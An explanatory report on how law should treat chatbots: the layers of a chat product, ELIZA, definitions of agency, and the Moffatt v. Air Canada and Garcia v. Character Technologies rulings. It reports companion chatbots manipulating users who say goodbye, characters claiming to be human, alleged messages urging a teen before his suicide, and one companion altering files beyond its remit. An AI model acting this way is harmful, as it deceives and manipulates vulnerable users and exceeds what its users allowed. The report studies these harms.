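# When a conversational AI system should be regulated as an agent and not as an interface

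## What a chatbot consists of, and the question about it

A chatbot, or conversational system, is software that exchanges messages with a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. Banks and phone companies use chatbots to answer customers. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT take questions on any topic, and companion chatbots such as Replika offer friendship or romance. Since 2018 legislatures have put duties on the companies behind some of these products but not others. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of the field by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts five American states that passed chatbot laws in 2025. Deaths that led to lawsuits have added to the pressure for more laws. The laws differ in which chatbots they cover, partly because lawmakers have not settled whether a chatbot is a channel through which a company delivers something, like a web page, or a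 thing whose own behaviour towards people needs rules.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an audit of how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The audit consisted of 200 short conversations per app, each with four exchanges and then a goodbye, with the final replies sorted by hand. One reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six tactics to keep the user there. Some replies said the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something worth staying for. Others suggested that the departure would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or described holding the user back by force. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish,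 produced no such replies, so the technology does not automatically lead to them.

A law could treat that reply like part of a web form. Inspectors would then check what the page displays, what data it collects and whether the exit button works, and the goodbye message would probably pass. Or the law could treat the reply like the conduct of a salesman who steps between a customer and the door, where tone, timing and pressure all count. Web forms can manipulate people too. De Freitas and colleagues mention "confirm-shaming", which means labelling an opt-out button with something like "No, I like paying full price". But an inspector can read every label on a form in an afternoon, and each visitor sees much the same ones. A chatbot composes its reply for one person at one moment, so an inspector has to watch it over many conversations to learn how it behaves, roughly as the auditors did.

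### The layers of a chat product

A chatbot is a stack of software and text that feels to the user like one speaker, and several companies may have supplied its parts. The base is a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. The model keeps nothing between requests, so each time the user sends a message, the surrounding software assembles a new input from instructions, any notes it holds about the user, the conversation so far and the new message. The model produces a continuation, and the software shows it as the reply.

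The instructions usually come from the operator, the person or company that makes the system available to users and usually carries the legal duty. They are written in ordinary prose, set the persona, and are normally hidden from the user. Suppose a phone company and a companion app rent the same model, and their products differ only in these instructions. The phone company instructs the model to answer as the support desk, discuss only bills and coverage, and pass complaints to a member of staff. The companion app instructs it to answer as Mia, who is twenty-six, loves the user, misses them between conversations and never steps out of the role. A customer of each writes that it has been an awful day and they are off to bed. The support desk wishes them good night, while Mia may well ask them to stay and talk about it.

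Researchers also rely on this flexibility. De Freitas and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to play the human users in their audit by writing like a person chatting with a companion and asking follow-up questions. For a later experiment, they built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4, another OpenAI model. A single app can also offer both a companion and a general-purpose assistant. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) describe how xAI placed a character that engages in flirtatious and sexually explicit role-play inside the app for Grok, its general-purpose assistant.

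The operator does not always write the persona, though. Character.ai advertises millions of characters that its users have created, so a person may fall in love with a character that another member of the public wrote. People also turn to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for company and emotional support, although neither was designed as a companion. Knox and colleagues therefore count any system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended.

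Persistent memory is information about a user that the product keeps and uses in later conversations. The model itself retains nothing, so the software stores notes, such as that the user has a sister called Ana and an exam on Thursday, and adds them to later inputs. This memory can make a chatbot seem to know someone, and the operator can delete it or switch it off.

An unprompted message is a question, remark or notification that the system sends without being asked, beyond answering the user. It may be a question added to the end of an answer. A timer may also send the model a request when the user has written nothing, and the result is delivered as a phone notification. Using the stored notes described above, the system could send a message on Thursday evening to ask how the exam went.

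Some products also have tools, which let the model act outside the chat. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to refund an order, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text. The user interacts with the top layer, which is a screen with a name and perhaps a face, or a voice.

Lawmakers have hung their tests on different layers. The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes three ways of defining a companion chatbot: by what the system can do, by what it does in its exchanges with a user, and by what its maker designed or marketed it for. Other rules attach to the remaining parts of the product:

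| Layer | Legal test that turns on it |
|---|---|
| Language model | Capability-based definition, as in California's SB 243: can the system simulate a social relationship? |
| Operator's instructions | Function-based definition, as in the proposed federal GUARD Act: did the company design or market the system as a companion? Exemptions for customer service also depend largely on this layer. |
| Persistent memory | Interaction-based definition, as in New York's S-3008C: does the system retain information about the user across sessions? |
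| Unprompted messages | Interaction-based definition, again as in New York: does the system start emotionally oriented dialogue? |
| Tools | None of the three definitions. Tools matter when someone has to answer for a transaction that the system carried out. |
| Screen or voice | Duties to tell users that they are dealing with AI |

The capability test is harder to place than the table suggests, because whether a chatbot is "capable" of a relationship depends on whether one examines the model or the finished product. The model under the phone company's support desk could play Mia perfectly well, but the support desk's instructions mostly prevent it from doing so. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that definitions of this kind may also cover general-purpose assistants and tutoring tools, which is why many bills add exemptions.

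### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

The split between a program and its persona goes back to the first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the mid-1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the rules for a particular kind of conversation sat in a separate script, which the program read in as data. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) studied the surviving code and papers and found scripts for teaching mathematics, for psychiatric research and for a parody of Richard Nixon. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's own words back as questions.

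The program scanned each sentence for keywords listed in its script, some of which outranked others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind. The program could then reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Each keyword had patterns for splitting up a sentence, and each pattern had templates for building a reply.

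Weizenbaum works through the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program matches it to a pattern of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", which splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It then inserts the third piece between "What makes you think I" and "you" to produce the reply "What makes you think I hate you". A nonsense word in place of "hate" would have worked just as well, since no step depends on what the word means.

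When a sentence held no keyword, the program gave a stock remark such as "Please go on", or reused something the user had earlier said after the word "my". In Weizenbaum's published conversation, the user mentions near the start that a boyfriend had insisted on the visit. Much later the user types only "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The question reads like a therapist's insight, but the program produced it by adding a stock opening to a stored phrase. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) supports this account of the code. It reports that the restored original, running a corrected copy of the 1966 script, matched the published conversation except in two places.

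Under ELIZA's printed script, if a user wrote of being sad, unhappy, depressed or sick, the program could reply "I am sorry to hear you are", followed by the word the user had chosen. The highest-ranking keywords were "computer" and "machine", with replies such as "Do computers worry you". Users who brought up the nature of what they were talking to were therefore asked about themselves. Weizenbaum acknowledged that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding.

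Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The following year he wrote that his secretary had asked for some time with the program and, after a few moments, asked him to leave the room. She worked for the man who had written it, so she is very unlikely to have taken it for a person. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which *The Limits of Computation* quotes at length, Weizenbaum recalled how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, and wrote that short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants is now called the ELIZA effect.

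A notice that reads "this is a machine" would correct the subjects who took ELIZA for a human. It would do much less for someone like the secretary, who already knew it was a program, and many users today are like her. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post from around 2022 by a Replika user who knows that the companion is "an AI, a program, a machine", but still calls it real and worries about what will become of it if the conversations stop. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, participants knew from the start that Jessie was an AI companion. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after Jessie tried to delay the goodbye, and in 42.8% of them the participant had answered politely, sometimes with reassurance. This is weaker evidence of attachment than the Replika post, because politeness may be mere habit, but it suggests that people keep the manners of human conversation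 even when they know they are talking to a machine.

Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that this reaction, which Weizenbaum called delusional, is normal. People constantly supply meaning that a speaker has left out, and DOCTOR exploited a setting in which they supply nearly all of it. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he is ignorant of boats. On Shrager's account, Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying this kind of interpretation but never ran the experiments he had outlined. The early evidence is therefore mostly anecdote. Still, Shrager's explanation fits it better than delusion does, and if he is right, lawmakers cannot attribute the effect to a few fragile users.

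### Interface, agent and trigger

A conversational system is a *mere interface* when it gives access to information or a service and its conduct in the conversation needs no rules of its own. A chatbot that looks up phone bills is a clear example, since ordinary law on prices, privacy and false statements already covers most of what can go wrong. A system is a *regulable agent* when the rules are about its own conduct in conversation. This use of "agent" implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. A *trigger* is a fact about a system or its behaviour, such as keeping notes on a user or answering a goodbye with a plea to stay, that brings a duty into force. A law can have several triggers, so a support chatbot might remain an interface for most purposes and still come under a rule against claiming to be human.

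The behaviours at issue are deception, dependency and manipulation. *Deception* means causing a false belief, here about what the system is, feels or is qualified to do. Knox and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires wilful misrepresentation. Their definition fits human liars, but a court applying it to a chatbot would have to look for intent in the software or in somebody at the company. Nobody was sorry when DOCTOR printed "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", but a user could believe otherwise without anybody having lied.

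*Dependency* is reliance on the system that the user finds hard to reduce and that also harms the user or displaces other people. Someone with multiple sclerosis who runs the house through a voice assistant may be unable to give it up but much better off for having it, and that is not dependency in this sense.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of giving reasons. "Before you go, your prescription runs out on Friday" delays a goodbye by giving the user a reason to weigh, while "I want to say one more thing" delays it by withholding the reason and relying on curiosity. De Freitas and colleagues define the version they studied more narrowly, as a message that plays on a specific emotion, arrives after the user has signalled an intention to leave, and is meant to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability.

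None of this makes the software answerable to a court. *The Limits of Computation* recalls Weizenbaum's fear in 1972 that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says". The American chatbot laws and bills instead put their duties on operators, and most of the bills let state attorneys general enforce those duties with civil penalties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A legislator can do this without deciding whether software has legal personality, the standing to own property or to sue and be sued. Laws on dangerous dogs similarly regulate how a dog behaves, and the owner pays the fine. The comparison with the salesman holds only for the standard of conduct, because a customer can sue a salesman in person but has to sue the company behind a chatbot.

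## Decide whether the system is an agent

If a legislator asks an expert which chatbots are agents, to decide which ones need rules of conduct, the answer will depend on the expert's definition. One well-known definition counts a thermostat as an agent, while another excludes even ChatGPT.

The word "agent" also has two everyday meanings. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, distinguish "one who acts" from one who acts in place of another with permission. An estate agent is an agent in both senses. The tests below concern only the ability to act, since acting with permission is a matter for the law of agency and liability.

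### Tests from computer science

The broadest test comes from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that every program is an agent if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

One definition of an agent, published by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in 1995, requires four properties. *Autonomy* means that the system runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. *Social ability* means that it exchanges messages with other agents, possibly including people. *Reactivity* means that it notices changes in its surroundings and responds in good time, and *pro-activeness* means that it also takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.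 Pro-activeness is the most useful of the four for telling chatbots apart, because they all converse and respond but many never write first. A chatbot that ends each answer with a question is harder to classify.

Franklin and Graesser's own definition of an autonomous agent emphasizes time. The agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. A designer may have built in this agenda. A payroll program does not meet the definition because its payslips do not normally change what it reads next, and because it "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A thermostat does meet it, since the heat it switches on changes the temperature it reads a few minutes later.

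Franklin and Graesser counted a thermostat as an agent, and conceded that their class of agents was too large to be useful without further requirements. One property they suggested adding was "character", meaning a believable personality and emotional state. Companion apps sell this, but under their basic definition it doesn't affect whether a system is an agent. How a program runs matters more than its job. A spell checker that a writer runs at the end is typically not an agent, but one that monitors the typing and corrects errors as they occur might well be.

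### What the observer can see

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of it the observer can see. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, call a chosen set of observable features a *level of abstraction*. Someone tasting a wine records its colour and acidity, while someone ordering it records the maker, vintage and price, and both describe it correctly. Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system that is interactive (it can respond to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). They argue that each of these properties makes sense only at a stated level. For example, someone who watches a stone for ten seconds from ten metres away sees no interaction, but over a long enough period the stone erodes.

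Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, illustrates the point with MENACE, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of 304 positions has its own box, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the right box and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes one bead for each move MENACE made. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads of the same colours. Eventually MENACE stops losing. An opponent who sees only the moves would say that it has learned to play, but someone who sees the boxes can explain everything by counting beads. Floridi and Sanders say the same of machine-learning software. It looks like an agent to a user who has no access to the code, but someone who reads the code can see that it is simply following rules.

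The user and the operator of a chatbot nearly always view it at different levels. When the chatbot sends the Thursday message about how an exam went, the user sees an unprompted message from something that has learned about their life, so the chatbot appears to meet all three criteria. The operator sees a timer, a stored note and a model with fixed parameters. Both descriptions are accurate. Regulators have to start from the user's level when a rule concerns what users come to believe, and from the operator's level when it concerns who could have prevented a message.

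Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use these two levels to ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They imagine an agent controlled by a table of rules. They hold the designer fully responsible for the agent's behaviour if the agent cannot modify the table, and argue that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even if the agent can modify the whole table and learn.

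They were replying to Floridi and Sanders, whose *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) counts some software as a moral agent even though it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. An agent is good, on this view, if all its actions respect a set threshold, and evil if any action violates it. The two sides disagree about the label "moral agent", but both could accept a law that, like dangerous-dog law, sets a standard for one party's conduct and makes another party answer for it.

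The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* also leaves the inner workings aside. Taking this stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Someone playing against a chess program assumes that it wants to win, because nobody could follow its calculations during a game. The stance works well on modern chatbots, but a good prediction does not show that the system has feelings or commitments. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a common worry that people who take this stance will credit ChatGPT with commitment, responsibility and empathy, which it lacks. For example, a user who correctly predicts that a companion chatbot will protest at a goodbye may still be wrong to conclude that it will feel lonely.

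### A stricter account

Barandiaran and Almendros use a much more demanding definition, which Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009. An agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings (individuality). What counts as good or bad for it must follow from its own need to continue existing (normativity). It must also be the source of its actions, adjusting its interactions with the environment according to those norms (interactional asymmetry).

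A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all these conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its environment, its own makeup determines that sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it moves itself towards the sugar. A hospital patient benefits from a nurse's care, but the nurse is the one acting, so benefit alone is not enough for agency.

ChatGPT fails on individuality because people build and maintain it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be: the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware underneath. ChatGPT fails on normativity because nothing is at stake for it and its developers set its training goal. A model can often find mistakes in its earlier output, but Barandiaran and Almendros say it does so only when prompted. That evidence is weaker now because, as they also note,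 developers build this kind of checking into "reasoning" models.

A model only partly fails the test of interactional asymmetry. It waits for a prompt, but it also takes in its own output as it writes, and with added memory, planning and tools it can do more without further prompting from the user. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. They acknowledge that a philosopher who defines the mind by information processing could comfortably call ChatGPT an agent, because it draws inferences from something like a model of the world.

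They warn against taking their conclusion as reassurance. They argue that people who dismiss language models as simple statistics often attribute most of the risk to hype, and expect that risk to fade once everyone sees through the hype. This view overlooks what the systems can actually do to people.

### Six systems compared

The table below applies the five tests to six systems. Franklin and Graesser judged the thermostat themselves, as did Floridi, and Barandiaran and Almendros judged language models. The other entries apply the definitions to new cases, and some are debatable.

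| System | Four properties (1995) | Acts over time (1996) | Three criteria, at the user's level | Intentional stance | Self-maintaining individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: it does not converse | Yes | No: it never acts without a stimulus | Adds nothing to knowing the setting | No |
| Scripted FAQ bot | No: it never takes the initiative | No: it answers and stops | No | Adds nothing to reading the script | No |
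| ELIZA | No: it only replies | Arguably, during a session | No: it waits for the user | Tempting, but predicts badly | No |
| Chat model without memory | Mostly no | Arguably, during a conversation | No: it waits for the user | Useful | No |
| Companion that sends unprompted messages | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also remembers | Useful | No |
| Assistant that books and emails | Yes | Yes, while a task runs | Yes, if it learns from use | Useful | No, though closest on being the source of its actions |

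The thermostat passes Franklin and Graesser's test because its heating affects its next reading, but it fails Floridi's because it changes only in response to a stimulus. ELIZA is a borderline case on the test of acting over time. Its questions are meant to draw out the user's next sentence, so its output shapes its later input, but it is idle whenever the user is. An FAQ bot's answer may also lead to another question, but the bot isn't designed to elicit one.

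The companion in the table differs from the chat model by little more than a timer and a file of notes, so agency in these senses belongs to the finished product. None of the six systems meets the strict definition, because its conditions describe living things. A chatbot law that used this definition to set its scope would therefore cover none of them.

These definitions were never meant to have legal consequences. Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, and Barandiaran and Almendros wanted to know what kind of thing ChatGPT is. Russell and Norvig described the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

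### Agency by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a profile. They score a system from 0 to 5 on each of four scales:

- *Autonomy* is how far it can act without outside direction or control.
- *Efficacy* combines how much it can change its environment with what kind of environment that is: simulated, physical, or "mediated", where it affects the world only through people.
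- *Goal complexity* runs from a single direct aim to goals that the system must break into many parts and balance against one another.
- *Generality* is the range of tasks it can handle.

ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores 2 for autonomy and efficacy, and 3 for goal complexity and generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the other dimensions. A Waymo self-driving car scores 2 for generality and 4 for the others. Both chat systems are now old. They also use different models, so the gap between their scores is not due to tools alone.

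Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the scores to guide oversight. They think periodic review may be enough for a system that automates one task under supervision, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Complex goals make a system harder to test. An evaluator can compare a machine's document summary with a human one, but will find it much harder to judge a long plan that trades several aims against each other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly because new tools or memory can change its profile even when the underlying model stays the same. Under this approach, a companion app would need reassessment if an update added unprompted messages.

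The efficacy scale suits companions less well. A system with minor impact scores 3 if it acts on the physical world and only 2 if it acts through people. The lower score makes sense for medical software whose suggestions a doctor reviews, since the doctor can stop a mistake. But a companion affects the user directly, so the user isn't a safeguard in the way the doctor is. The goodbye messages that De Freitas and colleagues audited needed no tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a loose proxy for causal power and say that the weightings may need adjusting. Their scale could give a companion a higher score for a larger impact, but only after someone had found out how it affects its users.

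### Companions that users experience as independent

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, studied how developers build companions that have memory, timers and tools, and then how users experience them. For the first part, they read the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects: four companions, four assistants with similar mechanisms, one system that its makers offer as both, and three reusable components. They recorded how each handled memory, persona, contact with the user, background activity and actions outside the chat. They did not run the software, so the findings concern what it is set up to do.

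Companions and assistants share much of the same design. Typically, code determines when the model can act, and the model chooses the action. In the companion pulse, a timer called a heartbeat runs while the user is away and prompts the model to choose between exploration, creative work, contacting the user, and rest. The system records even rest as an episode in the companion's own history. The assistant Sentient merges duplicate records and resolves contradictions while the user is away.

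Systems also differ in why they contact users. Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, while the companion Miru sends a light greeting after a long silence. Feng and colleagues point out that a user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but dismissing a message that says "thinking of you" may feel like a rebuff.

The projects also differ in what can stop a message. Sentient's code holds back notifications during quiet hours. GAIA, another assistant, relies only on a prompt instruction to stay silent if something triggers the model by mistake. The companion add-on dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a set marker for taking no action. A user who gets an unwanted message at night cannot tell whether a safeguard failed, the model didn't follow an instruction, or the software worked as designed.

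For the second part, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. All were women aged 19 to 37, found through one social media platform. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and six had never programmed before. One woman had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, after a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, which moved her. She knew she had programmed the waking, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

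Other participants changed their systems to suit what they took to be the companion's wishes. One set up a file for desires that the companion might never be able to fulfil. Another deleted many of her instructions after the companion complained that they were too controlling. The participants still kept some authority. When a companion altered files on one participant's computer and broke its own messaging connection, she restricted it to read-only access.

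Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy at the points where the set-up leaves the model a choice, which they see as consistent with Dennett's stance. The interviews cannot show how common the experience is, because these women had chosen to build a companion and most wanted a partner. The researchers also did not verify what participants said about their own systems. But the study is strong evidence against the idea that people see a companion as independent only because they do not know how it works, since these participants had built the mechanism themselves. Feng and colleagues apply this finding to California's SB 243, which in their view relies largely on telling users that they are talking to AI.

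### From agency to regulation

The best reason to regulate agents more heavily is that their behavior is harder for operators to foresee. The operator of an FAQ bot can read every answer before launch. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, repeats Russell and Norvig's remark that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. If so, a more autonomous system acts more often on things its designer never knew about. Nobody told the companion in the interview to look up that school, and it could as easily have picked a subject the user wanted to forget.

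Mistakes also build up when no person checks each step. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a booking takes twenty steps, and each independently goes right 98% of the time, the whole booking succeeds only about two times in three. In an ordinary chat, the user can ignore or correct a wrong answer. An assistant that sends emails and spends money therefore needs controls that a chat model doesn't need, such as asking for confirmation before a payment. One participant in the study by Feng and colleagues set that rule for her own AI companion when it ordered takeaway food.

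This argument supports supervising certain powers, but it does not make agency a good test of who should be regulated at all. A thermostat is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, yet it needs no rules for conversation. A scripted bot that introduces itself as "Anna, one of our nurses" fails every test in the table, but a patient may still believe it and follow its advice. The argument from foresight is reversed in this case, because the company wrote that line and could have read it before any patient did, so it has less excuse than the operator of a model that unexpectedly produced the same words.

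A law limited to agents would also be easy to avoid. An operator could switch off the timer, and the companion would drop to the level of the ordinary chat model on most of the tests. It could still plead with users at the end of a conversation, because those pleas are replies to something the user wrote and require no initiative.

Calling a system an agent can also blur responsibility. Feng and colleagues describe outcomes that developers, users and the model produce together but that people may come to see as the agent's own decisions. An operator facing a complaint might prefer to attribute the outcome to the agent. But Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that a system's ability to learn does not release its designers from responsibility.

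A legislator can still ask about agency by considering each of a system's powers separately. Someone must decide when a system that can start conversations should stay silent, and when one that can spend money has to ask first. A ban on posing as a nurse doesn't require this analysis, and should cover Anna's script as well as the most autonomous assistant.

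## Decide who answers for what the system says

If Anna, the scripted nurse, gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient cannot sue Anna and has to find a company to sue instead. Which company that is, and how hard the case is to win, depend on whether a court treats the advice as the operator's own statement, the act of an agent working for the operator, the effect of a defective product, or constitutionally protected speech.

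| The words are | Who pays | What the claimant must usually prove |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own statement | The operator | The statement was false or misleading, the operator was careless about it, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by it |
| The act of an agent | The principal, meaning whoever put the agent to work | The agent was doing its job, and a person who did the same would be liable |
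| The effect of a defective product | The maker, and sometimes the suppliers of its parts | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the injury |
| Protected speech | Often nobody | The words fall under an exception, or the speaker had a guilty state of mind |

A claimant can plead several of these theories at once. The product theory has the widest reach because it can make the firm that supplied the model liable, as well as the firm that runs the app. Under strict liability, the maker is liable for a defect even if it took care. For design defects, however, courts often weigh the product's risk against its usefulness, which makes the maker's care relevant again.

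American operators could also argue that the words are somebody else's. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another party provided, so a forum is not normally liable for its members' libels. This argument fits a chatbot badly, because the operator's own software composes the reply and the statute treats anyone who helped to create or develop content as a provider of it. An operator's best case would be a persona that another user wrote, as on Character.ai. Even then, the user has written only a few lines of description, and the company's system writes the conversation.

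### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's words is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a few hundred Canadian dollars. The facts were mostly undisputed. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and its support chatbot told Moffatt that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

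The chatbot's reply was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said anything about late claims. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the refund within the week.

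Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, and a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not refund the difference, so Moffatt, without a lawyer, took the airline to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

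Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", and counted the chatbot among them. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The "separate legal entity" phrase, which made the case famous, is Rivers's reading of the argument and not the airline's wording. The argument was weak in either form, because employers ordinarily answer for what their staff tell customers in the course of the job. Air Canada would probably have lost even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was an agent.

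The tribunal member wrote that a chatbot, though interactive, is still just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He therefore treated the case as an ordinary claim of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, that its statement was misleading, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full price. It was reasonable to rely on the chatbot without checking the linked page, since the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also invoked the terms of its tariff but never produced them.

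Moffatt had asked for $880. Rivers calculated what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges, and awarded $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Rivers reached this result without knowing what kind of chatbot it was, because Air Canada gave no information about that. He didn't need to know this to decide a claim about a false statement on refunds, and in this report's terms he treated the chatbot as a mere interface. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision, but the reasoning is ordinary enough for them to adopt. It would help much less if a companion chatbot begged someone not to leave. "I'll miss you" is harder to prove false than a statement about refunds, and a lost night's sleep has no market value to use in calculating damages.

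### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, along with its two founders and Google. The facts that follow are her allegations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to take them as true because the defendants had asked it to dismiss the case before hearing evidence.

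Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for ages twelve and up. He talked to characters that played a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to imitations of two queens from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women's interest. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone in his room, left the school basketball team and wrote that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his troubles. His parents eventually took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the character about coming home to it. Its replies urged him to come, and he died soon afterwards.

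Garcia's complaint was partly about what the characters said about sex and suicide, and otherwise about how the company had built the app. The app did not verify users' ages, give them a way to report problems, or let them block indecent content. The characters stuttered and typed "Uhm" to seem nervous, and an ellipsis appeared beside their names as if someone were typing. When asked, many of them insisted that they were real people.

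This division mattered because American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Judges had rejected claims that a video game, or the *Dungeons & Dragons* books, were defective because of what they had inspired players to do. In 2022, however, a Florida trial court held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product. A driver had hit someone who then blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the court found that this claim arose from the app's design. The *Garcia* court drew the same line in May 2025, holding that Character.ai was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from the ideas or expressions within it. The judge reasoned that Sewell's conversations had harmed him but were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

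That last step is important. An age check might have kept Sewell off the app, and it is clearly not an idea. A stutter is harder to classify because it is part of what the character says, but it is also a design choice, since the company allegedly programmed its characters to have human mannerisms. The same is true of the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye, if an operator's hidden instructions call for them. A claimant would cite the instructions as evidence of design, the company would reply that the pleas are part of a conversation, and the ruling does not settle who would win.

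The court let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men it was forbidden to serve. But the company still had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and it had mostly compared the output to video-game characters and social media. The court found that the defendants had not explained how the output resembled those things, or why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". It drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in 2024 about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. The court concluded that it was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. It did not rule that the output was not speech, though people sometimes describe the decision that way.

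The court also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google supplied the specialised computing the app needed to run, and that Google employees had researched the dangers of such models. The court found these allegations sufficient to let her argue that Google had made a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. A cloud company that rents out routine services to everyone faces less legal risk, since the court stressed how closely Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

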